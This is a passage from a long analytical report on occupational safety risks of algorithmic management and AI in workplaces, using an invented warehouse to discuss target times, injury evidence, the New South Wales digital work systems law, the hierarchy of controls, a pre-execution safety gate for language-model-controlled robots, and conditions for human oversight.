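Safety officers can begin without understanding the model. They can read injury records, measure air quality, watch people work and talk to them, which are familiar methods that Sadowski calls "hazard-side" assessment. "System-side" assessment adds questions about the software, such as whether a ventilation system bought by a factory in humid Florida was trained in dry California. In the warehouse, an officer could compare reports of strains from before and after the model was introduced, then ask whether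 the developer had data on how pickers work in the last two hours of a shift.

Sadowski based the framework on an informal literature review and conversations with researchers and practitioners, and presents it as a starting point. NIOSH funded the work through a contract, and its director, Howard, summarised it with Sadowski on the institute's website in *Practical Strategies to Manage AI Hazards in the Workplace* (Sadowski and Howard, 2025). The original article carries a disclaimer that it does not necessarily represent NIOSH's official position. Nobody appears to have tested whether safety officers who use the framework find more hazards than those who do not.

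### A target time and a heavy carton

Rushed lifting is a good test of the distinction between tangible and psychosocial hazards. Suppose a picker lifts 12-kilogram cartons, and the model shortens the target time per carton from 50 seconds to 40. On Sadowski's account, the carton is the tangible hazard, which was already present. The shorter target changes the risk of lifting it and creates time pressure, a psychosocial hazard.

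This works well for a collision, because a forklift is dangerous whoever steers it, but less well for a strained back, which repetition helps cause. A target of 50 seconds per carton means 72 lifts an hour, or 576 in eight hours without a break. Cutting the target to 40 seconds raises this to 90 an hour, or 720 a shift. The picker lifts 144 more cartons, about 1.7 tonnes of extra weight, although no carton is heavier. If 576 lifts were tolerable and 720 are not, the software has arguably created a physical hazard.

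The other half of the distinction is also less firm than it looks, because the stress reaches workers indirectly, through the employer's rules. A target on a handset puts little pressure on pickers if nothing happens to those who miss it. They worry about it because a manager may use it to set their pay, discipline them or dismiss them.

Much of this dispute is about words, since the officer should look at the target time under either description, but how an employer records the hazard can affect which remedy it chooses. An employer that records the time pressure as psychosocial and the sore back as a lifting injury may offer counselling for one and training in lifting technique for the other, and leave the target at 40 seconds. Recording the harmful pace as one hazard, with both kinds of injury listed under it, makes that mistake less likely.

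### How algorithmic management can harm health

*Artificial intelligence for worker management* (Reinhold, Järvis and colleagues, 2022), a report for the European Agency for Safety and Health at Work (EU-OSHA), draws on a review of 138 papers and interviews with 22 experts. More intense work and loss of control over the job were among the risks that came up most often.

Work can become more intense without anyone ordering people to hurry. A program that times every scan records a gap of a few seconds between picks. The picker rests during that gap, but it looks like wasted time on a chart. At 90 picks an hour, cutting five seconds from each gap removes seven and a half minutes of rest an hour, or one hour over an eight-hour shift. Reinhold and colleagues describe systems that direct people to work without these short breaks, and warehouses that reward workers for finishing in half the time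 allowed.

The extra demand does more harm when workers can decide less for themselves. Researchers on work disability use the term "margin of manoeuvre" for a worker's freedom to find other ways of meeting a target without harming their health. A picker might work fast early and slow down later, alternate heavy and light items, or fetch the step stool. A model that fixes both the order of the picks and the time for each leaves little of this freedom, so moving the same number of cartons is harder on the body.

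Constant monitoring takes away what control workers still have over their pace. A picker who could quietly take ten seconds longer on a bad day can't do so if the delay shows up on a dashboard. *Example opportunities and risks of AI and digital technologies* (2026), a fact sheet from the government policy body Safe Work Australia, links high demands, low control and fatigue to monitoring that stops people adjusting their pace. It adds that people can work harder simply because they know they are being watched. Reinhold and colleagues cite an office example, in which software at the British bank Barclays measured time at desks and the length of toilet breaks, and told staff when a break was too long. Such monitoring also raises privacy questions, but it can harm health even where everyone has agreed to it.

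Workers also tend to get less help from other people. A supervisor who assigned the work in person might notice a limp and move someone to the packing bench, but one who watches scan times has less reason to walk the floor. Colleagues have less reason to help too, because a picker who takes 40 seconds per pick loses three picks by spending two minutes on someone else's awkward load. Reinhold and colleagues list weaker support from managers and unhealthy competition among the risks, and muscle and joint disorders, heart disease, anxiety and burnout among the possible results.

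These steps reinforce one another, but few require AI. A strict foreman with a stopwatch could produce the same sequence. Reinhold and colleagues acknowledge that the researchers they reviewed often failed to separate AI from simple rule-based programs, and that studies of the effects on workers were still rare. Their review is better read as an account of what closely paced and monitored work can do than as a measure of what machine learning adds. Software plausibly extends close monitoring to more workers and tasks, since no foreman could time every pick by 60 people.

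### When software lightens the load

Software's control over who does what can also protect people. Suppose 120 heavy picks arrive in an hour for 60 pickers. If the software spreads them evenly, each picker gets two. If it assigns them to whoever finishes soonest, and the same ten people are always the quickest, those ten get twelve each and the other fifty get none. A human supervisor would struggle to keep count well enough to spread the picks evenly.

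Safe Work Australia's fact sheet lists opportunities as well as risks. Software can check that a driver has taken enough rest, use past data to predict fatigue, or label distressing files so that fewer people have to open them. Autonomous machines can take over work in dangerous places. In the warehouse, vehicles that bring shelves to the pickers save them a good deal of walking and pushing.

HSF Kramer, a law firm that advises employers, goes further and asks whether safety law might one day oblige a company to use AI. Australian employers must reduce risks as far as is reasonably practicable, and what is practicable depends partly on which safeguards exist. After a serious incident with a shuttle car at a coal mine, the Queensland regulator told mine managers to evaluate more engineering controls, in particular AI or infrared cameras. The argument is sound but limited, because a camera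 that detects a person behind a vehicle is a much easier case than a program that both shortens target times and predicts fatigue.

Software meant to protect workers can also create hazards. If managers rely on a program to detect fatigue, they may disregard a worker who says he is tired. An employer may also introduce a device for safety and later use its data to judge performance, which Safe Work Australia calls "scope creep". For example, an employer could give pickers a wristband that warns them of strain, then use its data to rank them.

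### What the evidence can show

The broadest evidence comes from EU-OSHA's 2019 survey of enterprises, which covered more than 45,000 workplaces in 33 European countries. The agency interviewed the person at each site who knew most about health and safety. About 12% of workplaces in the European Union used machines, systems or computers that determined the content or pace of work, and about 8% used them to monitor performance. Reinhold and colleagues compared the risks reported at sites with and without such technologies, then used regressions to identify which other workplace features were associated with them.

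A survey like this can show where the technology is used, but it is poor evidence of what the technology does. The outcome in the regressions was whether a site used the technology, not whether anyone got hurt. Sites already under heavy time pressure may also be the most inclined to buy a pacing system. The questions about pace did not distinguish a trained model from an old assembly line. The answers came from people responsible for safety, who may not know how the work feels during a night shift.

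Much of the evidence on injuries comes from Amazon's warehouses. In December 2024 the majority staff of the US Senate's health and labour committee, then chaired by Bernie Sanders, reported on an 18-month inquiry based on company documents and more than 130 interviews with workers. They calculated that Amazon's warehouses had recorded over 30% more injuries than the industry average in 2023. They also described Project Soteria, an internal study begun in 2020 that had found a link between the speed of work and injuries, and accused the company of refusing to act on the findings.

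Amazon replied that the report relied on outdated documents and unverifiable anecdotes. It said a second internal team had reviewed Soteria and found the analysis wrong. It also said its US recorded injury rate fell 28% between 2019 and 2023.

Neither side's headline figure shows whether pace causes injury. An injury rate can be above average because of the type of work or because one company records minor injuries more carefully than another. After a 28% fall, the rate can still be too high, and better equipment could have caused the fall while the pace stayed the same. Soteria is more relevant because it examined speed itself, using the company's own records. But Amazon holds the data, so outsiders cannot tell whether the first team or the second was right. The interviews are useful for describing how people get hurt, but they cannot show how often.

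In *Lucy and the Chocolate Factory*, Gordon Burtch, Brad Greenwood and Kiron Ravindran used the injury records that US employers file with the federal safety regulator to compare Amazon warehouses with and without robots. Severe injuries were about 40% lower in the warehouses with robots, but less severe ones were 77% higher. A likely explanation is that robots take over the dangerous hauling and leave people standing in one place, repeating the same movements faster.

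Counting severe and minor injuries separately can change the conclusion about whether robots make a warehouse safer. If a conventional warehouse had ten of each in a year, the same percentages would give a robotic one six severe injuries and about eighteen minor ones. The robotic warehouse would seem more dangerous judged by total injuries, which would rise from 20 to 24, but safer judged by severe injuries alone. Whether the trade-off is worthwhile depends partly on how many of the minor strains become lasting ones, which an annual count does not measure.

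Other differences between the warehouses may explain part of the study's result, because Amazon chose which ones would have robots. The study also examined robots rather than the software that assigns tasks and sets targets. The two tend to be introduced together, so it is hard to say how much of the 77% a slower target could have prevented.

The best evidence of whether target times affect injuries would come from a randomized trial. An employer with 40 warehouses like the invented one, each with 60 pickers, could randomly choose 20 to receive longer target times for a year while the rest kept the old ones. If 6 in every 100 pickers are normally injured in a year, the 1,200 pickers with the old targets would have about 72 injuries. If longer targets reduced injuries by a third, the other group would have about 48, and chance alone would seldom produce that gap unless injuries clustered at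 a few sites. A single warehouse would be too small for this trial, because its 60 pickers would be expected to have 3.6 injuries a year with the old targets and 2.4 with the longer ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Where random assignment is impossible, researchers can follow many sites before and after a change and compare them with similar sites that did not change. This gives weaker evidence, but it shows whether the change or the harm came first. Any study design must also account for underreporting. A picker who fears for her score may not report a sore shoulder, so closer monitoring could reduce recorded injuries while increasing actual ones. A confidential survey asking workers about pain would help detect unreported injuries.

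### The New South Wales Act

On 12 February 2026, without waiting for such a trial, the parliament of New South Wales (NSW), Australia's most populous state, passed a law that applies workplace safety duties to this kind of software by name. *New Digital Work Systems Laws* (Greenwood, 2026) reported the change to members of Business NSW, an employers' association.

The law covers any "digital work system", which means "an algorithm, artificial intelligence, automation or online platform". This definition is wide enough to avoid arguments over whether a product is really AI, and it includes the simple rule-based programs that researchers have had trouble separating from trained models. Read literally, it also includes a spreadsheet formula that draws up a roster. The duty falls on a "person conducting a business or undertaking", which includes employers and, for example, companies that direct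 contractors. According to the law firm Holding Redlich, that person remains responsible even when somebody else's algorithm further up the chain allocates the work.

The wording appears in NSW Parliament's *Work Health and Safety Amendment (Digital Work Systems) Bill 2026* (2026). One clause adds the use of digital work systems to the general duty of care that businesses already owe. A new section, 21A, deals with the allocation of work. The business must ensure, so far as is reasonably practicable, that allocation by such a system does not put a worker's health and safety at risk. It must also consider whether the allocation creates any of four risks:

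- excessive or unreasonable workloads
- excessive or unreasonable metrics for assessing and tracking performance
- excessive or unreasonable monitoring or surveillance
- unlawful discrimination in practices or decisions

All four could occur in the warehouse. The heavy picks at the end of a shift are a workload problem. An hourly rate that counts the minutes when a vehicle blocks the aisle is arguably an unreasonable metric. Timing the gaps between scans is monitoring. If the developer trained the model mostly on data from young, fit pickers, targets that an older or disabled colleague can't meet may amount to discrimination.

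The list covers only some of the mechanisms of harm, omitting too little say over pace and the loss of a supervisor's help. The bill also does not define "excessive or unreasonable", so inspectors and courts must decide whether 40 seconds is too short. The wider duty partly fills the gap because it covers any risk to health and safety from the allocation of work. An employer who wrote a careful memo about the four risks without changing the targets would seem to have met the duty to consider, but could still breach the duty to ensure. If a vehicle hit someone because its brakes failed, the general duty of care would apply, since the allocation of work did not cause the harm.

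The most disputed part of the Act concerns inspection. In NSW, union officials with a permit from the state's Industrial Relations Commission may enter a workplace to look into a suspected breach of safety law. According to *Development of the Digital Work Systems Guidelines*, a page from the state's safety regulator, SafeWork NSW, they can already inspect any work system there, including a digital one. The Act adds the power to require "reasonable assistance" from the business in accessing and examining the system. This is a substantial addition for a trained model, because an official would learn nothing from the server without someone to log in and explain the data. A company that refuses to help risks a fine of up to A$66,770, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons.

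Officials must give between 48 hours' and 14 days' notice, which suits inspecting a fixed program better than one that keeps changing. The warehouse's developer retrains the task model every week, so after 14 days' notice the official would find a model two versions newer than the one that set the target in the complaint. The bill did not require businesses to keep old versions. Guidelines on the power could provide for a record of past target times, which would be more useful to an official than the model itself.

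Very little of this is in force. The Act received assent on 18 February 2026, but SafeWork NSW's *Work Health and Safety Amendment (Digital Work Systems) Act 2026 (Amendment Act)* explains that only the provisions for developing the guidelines had started. The regulator planned two rounds of consultation with selected groups, then four to six weeks of public consultation. As of June 2026 the government had not set a start date for the remaining provisions, and HSF Kramer still called the duties "impending" after late July. Holding Redlich reads the Act as allowing the duties to start before the guidelines are published, while SafeWork NSW expects the duties to start afterwards. Either way, the inspection power must wait until at least a month after the guidelines are published.

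Pickers still have some protection during the delay. SafeWork NSW describes the change to the general duty as a clarification, since businesses already had to protect workers from every kind of risk. Thomsons' *AI at work* likewise says that national guidance issued on 23 July 2026 treats AI as a safety matter under existing duties. Even before the Act, an inspector who could show that the target times were injuring people would have had a case, though it might have been harder to explain to a court.

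### Unions, employers and the national review

Most Australian states and territories base their safety laws on a shared model, and in September 2024 ministers asked for a review of that model. Safe Work Australia's *Best Practice Review of the model Work Health and Safety laws* (2026) summarises the consultation, which drew 118 written responses, more than 100 meetings and over 900 survey responses. Unions and employers disagreed on several issues relevant to software.

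| Question | Unions | Employers and industry groups |
|---|---|---|
| Should union officials have wider powers on site? | Yes, including to take photographs, videos and measurements | Some feared misuse of the information and wanted limits, such as a ban on live streaming |
| Should unions be able to prosecute? | Yes, as in NSW, to deter breaches | Some had strong concerns about unions bringing criminal cases |
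| Should codes of practice be mandatory? | Yes | Most employer bodies said no, because this could hold back innovation |
| What should be done about psychosocial hazards? | More regulations | More support and information for businesses |

The two sides disagreed over whether the law needs further safeguards for AI, and industry groups disagreed among themselves over new regulations and codes. Opinion on the NSW duty was mixed. Broad principles for emerging risks such as AI had strong support, with detailed, enforceable standards kept for high-risk hazards. This approach is sensible for a technology that changes every few months, but a picker can cite a numerical limit more easily than a broad principle.

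The unions' case is based on unequal access to information. *Unions urge AI workplace protections in Senate inquiry* (Sugue, 2026) reports that the Australian Council of Trade Unions (ACTU) told a parliamentary inquiry in November 2026 that workers face opaque decisions with little real consultation. The ACTU asked for a regulator with enforcement powers over AI at work. If only the employer can see how the model sets a time target, workers who feel it is too short cannot easily prove it.

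Employers' two main replies concern access to data and consistency between states. HWL Ebsworth, another law firm, quotes the NSW opposition's Scott Farlow, who objected that the inspection power gave permit holders access to information "they have no right to access". Some industry representatives, particularly in construction, also suspect that unions use safety powers for industrial disputes. On consistency, a company with warehouses in four states would rather follow one rule than four, and business groups complained that states were changing their laws without national discussion. Some regulators answered that national changes take so long that states act alone.

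Guidelines can do a good deal to address the worry about data by limiting union officials to the records relevant to a suspected breach. It is harder to see how a union could investigate a harmful pace without access to the target times. Even with access, an official might need a specialist to interpret what the business hands over.

The review's final report came out on 19 October 2026. According to ACTU's *Unions back major safety overhaul to keep up with new workplace risks* (2026), it calls for a national strategy on AI and emerging technologies to address surveillance, work allocation, work intensity and reduced worker control. It also recommends stronger rights to representation and consultation. The four subjects are close to the ways algorithmic management does harm, and they include the loss of control that the NSW list leaves out. However, a strategy would not itself impose duties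 on employers, and any change to the model laws would bind them only once their state or territory had adopted it.

The ACTU supports its case with the 222 Australian workers who died of traumatic injuries in 2025, the most since 2012. That figure does not measure strain from target times, which builds up slowly and seldom kills anyone. Slow harm is also harder to prosecute. One regulator told the review that it is hard to gather evidence for a prosecution when no harm has occurred. A picker's back may take three years to wear out, but prosecutions must be brought within two years, a limit that some regulators and unions called a major barrier.

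## Prevention by design: which controls come first and who can apply them

Once its duties take effect, the New South Wales Act will require businesses to keep the allocation of work from harming anyone, but it does not specify how. The hierarchy of controls lists possible measures in the order to try them, from removing a hazard first to protective equipment last. Most AI safeguards fit somewhere in that order, but their position can depend on design details that a buyer would have to ask about.

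### Ranking the warehouse's safeguards

The table ranks seven measures open to the invented warehouse's employer.

| Safeguard | Level | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| No target times: the model assigns picks, and pickers set their own pace | Elimination | There is no target to rush for |
| A fence around the vehicles, which deliver shelves to fixed stations | Engineering | Pickers cannot enter the lane, however late they are |
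| A hard limit on target times | Engineering | A separate check replaces any target that is too short |
| An independent speed limiter on each vehicle | Engineering | It caps the speed even if the driving software is wrong |
| Review by the supervisor | Administrative | It works only if the supervisor notices a problem and has time to act |
| Training | Administrative | Pickers must remember it and be free to follow it |
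| Safety boots and bright vests | Protective equipment | They may reduce collision injuries but do nothing about pace |

Leaving target times out of the model removes the hazard only if nobody brings them back. If a supervisor handed out 40-second targets on paper, the harmful pace would continue even though the software no longer set it. Without target times, the model could still assign picks and share the heavy ones evenly. The employer would be less able to predict when an order will be ready, but could estimate this from the whole shift's output.

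A fence along the vehicle lane protects pickers better than a rule against crossing it, because a picker who is behind on her target can't ignore a fence to save a few seconds. Someone must still go inside the fence to clear a jam, so the gate needs a switch that stops the vehicles when the gate opens.

A hard limit counts as an engineering control only if it works without anyone's cooperation. If the employer writes minimum times in a manual and asks the developer to respect them, the limit is administrative. A setting that the site manager can lower in a busy week is not much better. A small separate program that checks every target before it reaches a handset is stronger. But it protects pickers only if its minimum times are long enough, and a minimum of 35 seconds does not protect a picker who needs 45.

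The speed limiter makes collisions less likely and less severe. A vehicle's kinetic energy and braking distance grow with the square of its speed, so capping the speed at 1 metre per second instead of 2 cuts each to a quarter. But slower vehicles deliver shelves later. If the target times stay the same, pickers in a warehouse without a fence will have more reason to cut across the lane, so the employer has to change the speed and the targets together.

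### Safeguards that resist ranking

The Queensland mining regulator listed AI cameras that detect people near a machine as engineering controls, which is right if the camera stops the machine. If it only sounds an alarm, it is closer to an administrative control in practice, because somebody has to hear the alarm, believe it and move.

False alarms make the difference larger. Suppose a camera checks 1,000 encounters between people and vehicles in a shift, and five of them are dangerous. If it catches 95% of the dangerous ones and reacts wrongly to 2% of the others, it will sound about 25 alarms, 20 of them false. Workers may soon ignore the alarms. A camera that stops the vehicle doesn't depend on their attention, but 20 needless stops a shift would tempt people to switch it off.

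The camera may also fail to recognise some workers if its developer trained it on an unrepresentative sample. If the aim is to shut down machinery when someone enters a restricted area, Sadowski suggests asking whether a laser curtain or a door switch would be safer. Sadowski calls this elimination because the employer does without the algorithm. But the machinery is still there, so for the worker the door switch is an engineering control. The analyst can resolve this disagreement by stating which hazard the control is meant to address.

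Letting workers adjust their own pace is also hard to place in the hierarchy of controls. Safe Work Australia recommends designing automated systems so that workers can slow down, change tasks or pause for a break. A pause button looks like an engineering control because it is part of the equipment, but a picker who expects a pause to lower her score will not press it. The button counts as an engineering control only if the software leaves pauses out of the score.

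### A safety gate for robots that take spoken or written orders

Engineering controls are harder to design for a robot that accepts commands in ordinary language, because nobody knows in advance what people will ask for. In such a robot, a large language model turns the command into a plan and then into code. *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems* (Obi, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2026) introduces SafeGate, which examines each command before the robot acts.

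SafeGate first has a language model list the hazards. The model considers the command alone, then the surroundings, then the person the robot is serving. At each step it looks for four types of hazard: physical, psychological, operational (the task is beyond the robot's abilities) and consequential (the robot leaves a danger behind, such as an object someone could trip over). Software then matches each hazard to a human-written template containing the conditions for preventing it.

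Fixed rules reject a command if it involves a severe hazard that nothing can prevent, such as throwing a knife at a person. If critical information is missing or a hazard matches no template, they refer the command back to the user. Otherwise, they authorise it.

For an authorised command, the templates become a "task safety contract". It lists the conditions that must hold throughout the task, those that must hold before particular actions, and those that must stop the robot at once. The software checks the plan against this contract before the robot moves and again at every step. If the software halts the robot, the planner cannot override the halt.

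Obi and colleagues tested the decision stage on a benchmark of 230 commands, including 100 unsafe and 83 safe ones. They compared SafeGate with two language models working alone and with SELP and RoboGuard, two earlier systems that check commands against safety constraints.

| System | Safe commands accepted | Unsafe commands accepted | Ambiguous commands referred back to the user |
|---|---|---|---|
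| SafeGate | 92.8% | 0% | 28.3% |
| GPT-4o alone | 51.8% | 0% | 91.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash alone | 12.0% | 0% | 71.7% |
| SELP | 85.5% | 26.0% | Cannot ask |
| RoboGuard | 74.7% | 39.0% | Cannot ask |

SafeGate ran on GPT-4o, so the improvement over GPT-4o alone comes from the structure around the model. This is encouraging because it suggests that design can make an unreliable component safer. However, accepting none of 100 unsafe commands is still compatible with a true acceptance rate of up to about 3% on similar commands, and commands in real use may differ from those tested.

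The results in the last column are less encouraging. SafeGate should have asked for more information when a command was ambiguous, but it did so in fewer than three cases in ten. Obi and colleagues write that it authorised commands it could resolve through its own reasoning, though they concede that this behaviour "needs further work".

In 30 simulated household scenarios, SafeGate blocked every command, while RoboGuard let 28 through. All 30 scenarios were hazardous, so a system that refused every command would have done as well as SafeGate. The tests on a physical robot were qualitative and gave no success rates.

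SafeGate is an engineering control because it works without anyone watching, but it is weaker than a fence because its rules apply only to hazards that the language model has listed. If the model misses a hazard, the check passes and SafeGate authorises the command.

### The argument against relying on oversight

Advice on AI at work regularly asks for human oversight. For example, Mallesons' *New AI related changes to NSW Work Health and Safety laws*, a law firm's briefing, tells employers to ensure it for all digital work systems. The hierarchy of controls suggests that oversight should not usually be the main safeguard. The argument has three premises:

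1. Controls that need constant attention are less dependable than controls that do not.
2. Human oversight needs constant attention.
3. A stronger control is often practicable.

The first premise has good support from accident research. *Safety interventions for the prevention of accidents at work* (Dyreborg, Lipscomb and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 100 studies covering 120 interventions. Engineering controls reduced injuries more than other approaches, particularly when they did not depend on a "decision-to-use" at the workplace. Training was ineffective without other measures. Deciding to use a safeguard differs from paying constant attention, since a worker may put on goggles only once a shift. But if relying on that decision makes a control less effective, relying on someone to watch a screen for eight hours probably makes it less effective still.

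The second premise is true of oversight that involves watching the system as it runs. With one pick every 40 seconds, 60 pickers receive 43,200 assignments in an eight-hour shift, or three every two seconds. The supervisor can't review them all and has to rely on the software to flag the doubtful ones. (The next section covers experiments on how well overseers perform.) Other kinds of oversight take much less work. For example, the premise does not apply to a manager who must approve any change to the minimum target times, because these decisions are occasional and leave time to consult the pickers.

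For target times and vehicles, the third premise also holds. A simple program can check target times once somebody has measured the minimums. *Identification and control of potential occupational safety and health hazards* (Schulte, Kander and colleagues, 2026) cites the argument that an algorithm that can find workers' maximum output can also be programmed to keep their workload at a healthy level. The obstacle here is more likely to be lost output than difficult engineering.

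Engineering controls are harder to apply to open-ended tasks. If a care robot receives the command "bring the bottle from the fridge to the person in the bedroom", the danger depends on what is in the bottle and who is in the bedroom, and no designer can list every combination. Obi and colleagues accept that no library written by people can cover every hazard in a home. When SafeGate finds a hazard that has no template, it prompts the user to create one. The engineering control then depends on the care of a user who may just want the bottle.

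Designers can still limit what the robot can do without knowing what people will ask of it. Low speed, a weak grip and a locked medicine cupboard reduce the harm from many commands that nobody foresaw. They do not help if the robot brings an ordinary drink to someone who is allergic to it. A program that advises a nurse has no physical actions to limit, so the nurse's own judgement may have to be the main safeguard. An employer could also give the system a narrower job, or not use it for that job at all. This is elimination, which employers tend to forget about once they have bought the product.

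The argument therefore holds for the warehouse but is much weaker for general-purpose assistants. That matters because, as Schulte and colleagues note, generative systems and agents are coming into wider use. Even in the warehouse, it is only an argument against making oversight the main safeguard. A fixed limit can be wrong for a situation its designers did not expect, so somebody must be able to notice the mistake and stop the process. At Moerdijk, for example, the automatic valve closed as designed and trapped the gas.

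### Who knows the workplace and who can change the model

Setting the hard limit on target times takes knowledge from both the employer and the developer. The employer can find out how long a tired picker needs for a heavy pick, but often cannot alter the model. The developer, who can, has probably never seen the warehouse at the end of a night shift and may not know about the manager's bonus.

Sadowski divides controls by who can apply them. "Prevention through work design" covers what the employer can do, and "prevention through software design" covers what only the developer can do. For a self-driving forklift, the employer can teach everyone nearby how it behaves and tell them how the camera footage will be used. The developer can make the software explain its actions in terms people understand. The employer and developer need to choose the training data together, because the employer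 knows the site conditions and the developer knows how to use that information.

Some companies have in-house developers, which makes cooperation easier, but more often the developers work for an outside vendor. Sadowski is optimistic that vendors will respond to buyers who ask what they have done to protect workers' health. A chain with 40 warehouses could probably insist on a limit for target times, but the owner of a single warehouse buying a standard product may have to accept it as it is or not buy it.

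An employer without that leverage can still change what surrounds the model. It can build the fence, drop the bonus for each pick or, if the product allows, place its own check between the model and the handsets. The developer can learn from more injuries than a single employer can, but only if its customers report them. One warehouse has too few injuries in a year for its owner to learn much from them, while a developer with 50 such customers could study 50 times as many.

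### What the main frameworks offer

The EU Framework Directive of 1989, which governs prevention in European workplaces, sets nine general principles for employers, including avoiding risks, combating them at source, and replacing the dangerous with the less dangerous. Measures that protect everyone take priority over measures that protect individuals, and instructions to workers come last. Another principle requires employers to adapt the work to the individual, in particular to relieve monotonous work and work at a predetermined rate. A 40-second target sets a predetermined rate, so the directive already addresses the harmful pace. But these duties fall on the employer, who may be unable to change the model.

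EU-OSHA's policy brief on prevention, based on research by Reinhold and colleagues, recommends that developers assess risks during design and that employers do so when they introduce the system. Employers should repeat their assessment periodically, because a system that learns may become harmful after passing an earlier one. Most of the experts consulted saw workers' participation as the cornerstone of prevention. The brief also recommends that people be in command of the system at all times, but it doesn't rank this against stronger controls. Its advice is based on expert opinion, and it calls for the standard technical procedures that such risk assessments would need.

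*Integrating occupational health and safety into the artificial intelligence system life cycle* (Bierbrier and Jetha, 2026) offers a more detailed plan from Canada, which divides the life of an AI system into seven stages. The table lists the advice for each stage, as summarized in the Institute for Work & Health's *How to make AI healthier and safer for workers* (2026), and applies it to the warehouse.

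| Stage | Advice | In the warehouse |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Defining the purpose | Weigh efficiency against safety, assess the effects on jobs, and design the system with the workers concerned | Ask whether pickers need target times at all |
| 2. Acquiring data | Use data from the worksite, including hazards and injuries, and represent all workers | Include older pickers and the last two hours of shifts |
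| 3. Training the model | Have workers and safety professionals look for unsafe or biased behaviour, then adjust the training | Check whether the model treats a short rest as wasted time |
| 4. Testing | Try the system in dangerous situations and let workers report errors | Block an aisle and see whether the target time stops |
| 5. Deployment | Explain the system, assess its risks, add controls and train staff | Install the fence and show pickers how to report a harmful pace |
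| 6. Monitoring | Watch for new hazards and check incident reports for the system's part in them | Compare strains before and after the model's introduction |
| 7. Retirement | Train workers for the replacement, protect or destroy sensitive data, and document how the system worked | Destroy the pickers' scan histories but keep the measured minimum times |

The framework's main strength is that it starts before anyone has written the software, when hazards are still easy to eliminate. Its weakness is that many employers buy a finished product and so join at the fifth stage, after the developer has chosen the data and trained the model. These employers can only add controls to what they bought, but they could use the first four rows as questions for the supplier. The institute calls the framework preliminary, and Bierbrier says that recommendations for specific types of AI are still needed.

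None of this tells an employer how to know whether a system is safe enough to install. Howard and Schulte, in *Exploring Approaches to Keep an AI-Enabled Workplace Safe for Workers*, set out five options from NIOSH:

- The employer's safety staff learn enough computer science to check the system themselves, which would be a heavy burden for most.
- Developers and safety staff evaluate the system together, looking at the workers as well as the technology.
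- An independent auditor examines it. Auditing standards suited to AI do not yet exist, and trade secrets may put parts of the system out of reach.
- A certification body vouches for it. Developers will seek certificates only if customers or governments demand them.
- Safety practitioners assemble detailed evidence that the system is safe to operate, for instance in a safety case. There is little guidance on how to do this.

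A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use in a particular setting. This makes it more useful to the warehouse than a certificate, which could describe the product accurately without covering the manager's bonus. Joint evaluation deals most directly with the divided knowledge, and it could supply much of the evidence for the safety case. A small employer acting alone probably could not afford either.

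According to Safe Work Australia's July 2026 guidance, designers of AI and digital technologies also have a legal duty to design products without risks to health and safety, so far as is reasonably practicable. They must decide a product's intended use and limitations, identify its hazards, and assess and control the risks. They must also tell the businesses that use it about the hazards they found and any action still required. The developer of the task model would therefore have to disclose the lack of data on fatigue if it had recognised this as a hazard.

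Businesses must consult workers before introducing the technology and cooperate with others who share a duty over the same matter. Reports of sore backs in the warehouse could reach the developer this way, although the guidance does not describe any system for passing them on.

### Does AI need a process of its own?

In announcing the guidance, Safe Work Australia stated that the process for managing the risks of AI "remains the same as for any workplace hazard". Employers identify hazards, assess the risks, control them, then monitor and review the controls, consulting workers throughout.

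There are good reasons to manage AI hazards through existing safety processes rather than a separate one. Safety officers already deal with most of the hazards in the guidance, such as high demands and repetitive movement. The model regulations on lifting and psychosocial hazards apply whether or not software is involved. A separate process for AI would also lead to arguments about what counts as AI. The New South Wales parliament had to remove the word "software" from its definition of a digital work system after critics feared the definition would cover email. The state's general duty of care arguably covered the technology already.

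The argument against these steps is that they assume knowledge employers may not have, since few could check a trained model themselves. Controlling the risk may then require a change that only the developer can make. Retraining can also change the hazard between reviews, though the guidance requires a review before a software update likely to bring new risks.

Both sides are partly right. The four steps are the right ones for the warehouse, and machine learning doesn't require a fifth, but it is much less certain that an ordinary employer can carry them out. An employer could list collisions and time pressure as separate hazards and still miss how the late shelf connects them. Using STPA for the first step and the developer's disclosures for the second would keep the ordinary process, but it would take considerably more work than an employer might expect.

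### Evidence that design measures reduce harm

For accidents in general, the evidence supports prevention by design. Dyreborg and colleagues' conclusions are consistent with the hierarchy of controls, and combined programmes worked better when they included engineering controls. However, the reviewers rated only about a third of the 100 studies as high quality. Sixteen were randomized trials, 30 compared groups before and after a change, and 54 followed measurements over time. Lloyd's Register Foundation's *Occupational safety and health interventions* (2025), which summarises existing reviews, also found that many interventions are effective, but that few studies show how or why they work.

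There is very little evidence on how to control the hazards of AI itself. Schulte and colleagues examined 216 sources on its hazards to workers. Fewer than half proposed any controls, and hardly any of those controls had been tested empirically.

There is barely more evidence for tools that use AI to protect workers. Jetha, Bakhtari and colleagues (2025), in *Do occupational health and safety tools that utilize artificial intelligence*, searched for studies that measured such tools' effects on injury, illness or death. Of 1,255 articles, two qualified, and only one of those reached medium quality. In that trial, 94 engineers and clerical workers in Japan either followed a normal exercise routine or also received daily advice from a chatbot. After 12 weeks, the share with severe neck, shoulder or back symptoms had fallen from 77% to 33% with the chatbot, and from 76% to 67% without it. The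 participants rated their own pain. The chatbot changed their habits without changing their work, so the trial is not evidence for a warning camera or a limit on target times.

The older evidence can fill some of this gap. A fence keeps people away from a vehicle whether a person or a trained model is driving, so the findings on engineering controls should apply to collisions. They apply less well to a harmful pace of work, because Dyreborg and colleagues excluded repetitive strain injuries and purely mental harm, and their search ended in July 2015. The case for a hard limit on target times therefore rests mainly on the reasoning behind the hierarchy. A trial of longer target times would also be the best available test of that limit.

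## Human oversight: what a person needs in order to control the system

Fences and hard limits protect workers from dangers that designers foresaw. For other dangers, an employer needs a person who can notice that the system is going wrong and act in time. In human oversight, a person called the overseer monitors an AI system and can correct, override or stop it. Although oversight ranks low among controls, European law will require it for many AI systems used at work. An employer can easily appoint an overseer, but whether that person can control the system depends on the conditions they work under.

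### The conditions for effective oversight

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines oversight as effective if it makes harm less likely or less severe. Its framework draws on computer science, psychology, philosophy and law, and builds on earlier work by Sterz and colleagues, who set four requirements for an overseer. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) summarises these as causal power (the means to intervene), epistemic access (enough knowledge to recognise a risk and reduce it), self-control (not being exhausted or drunk, for instance) and fitting intentions (wanting to do the job properly).

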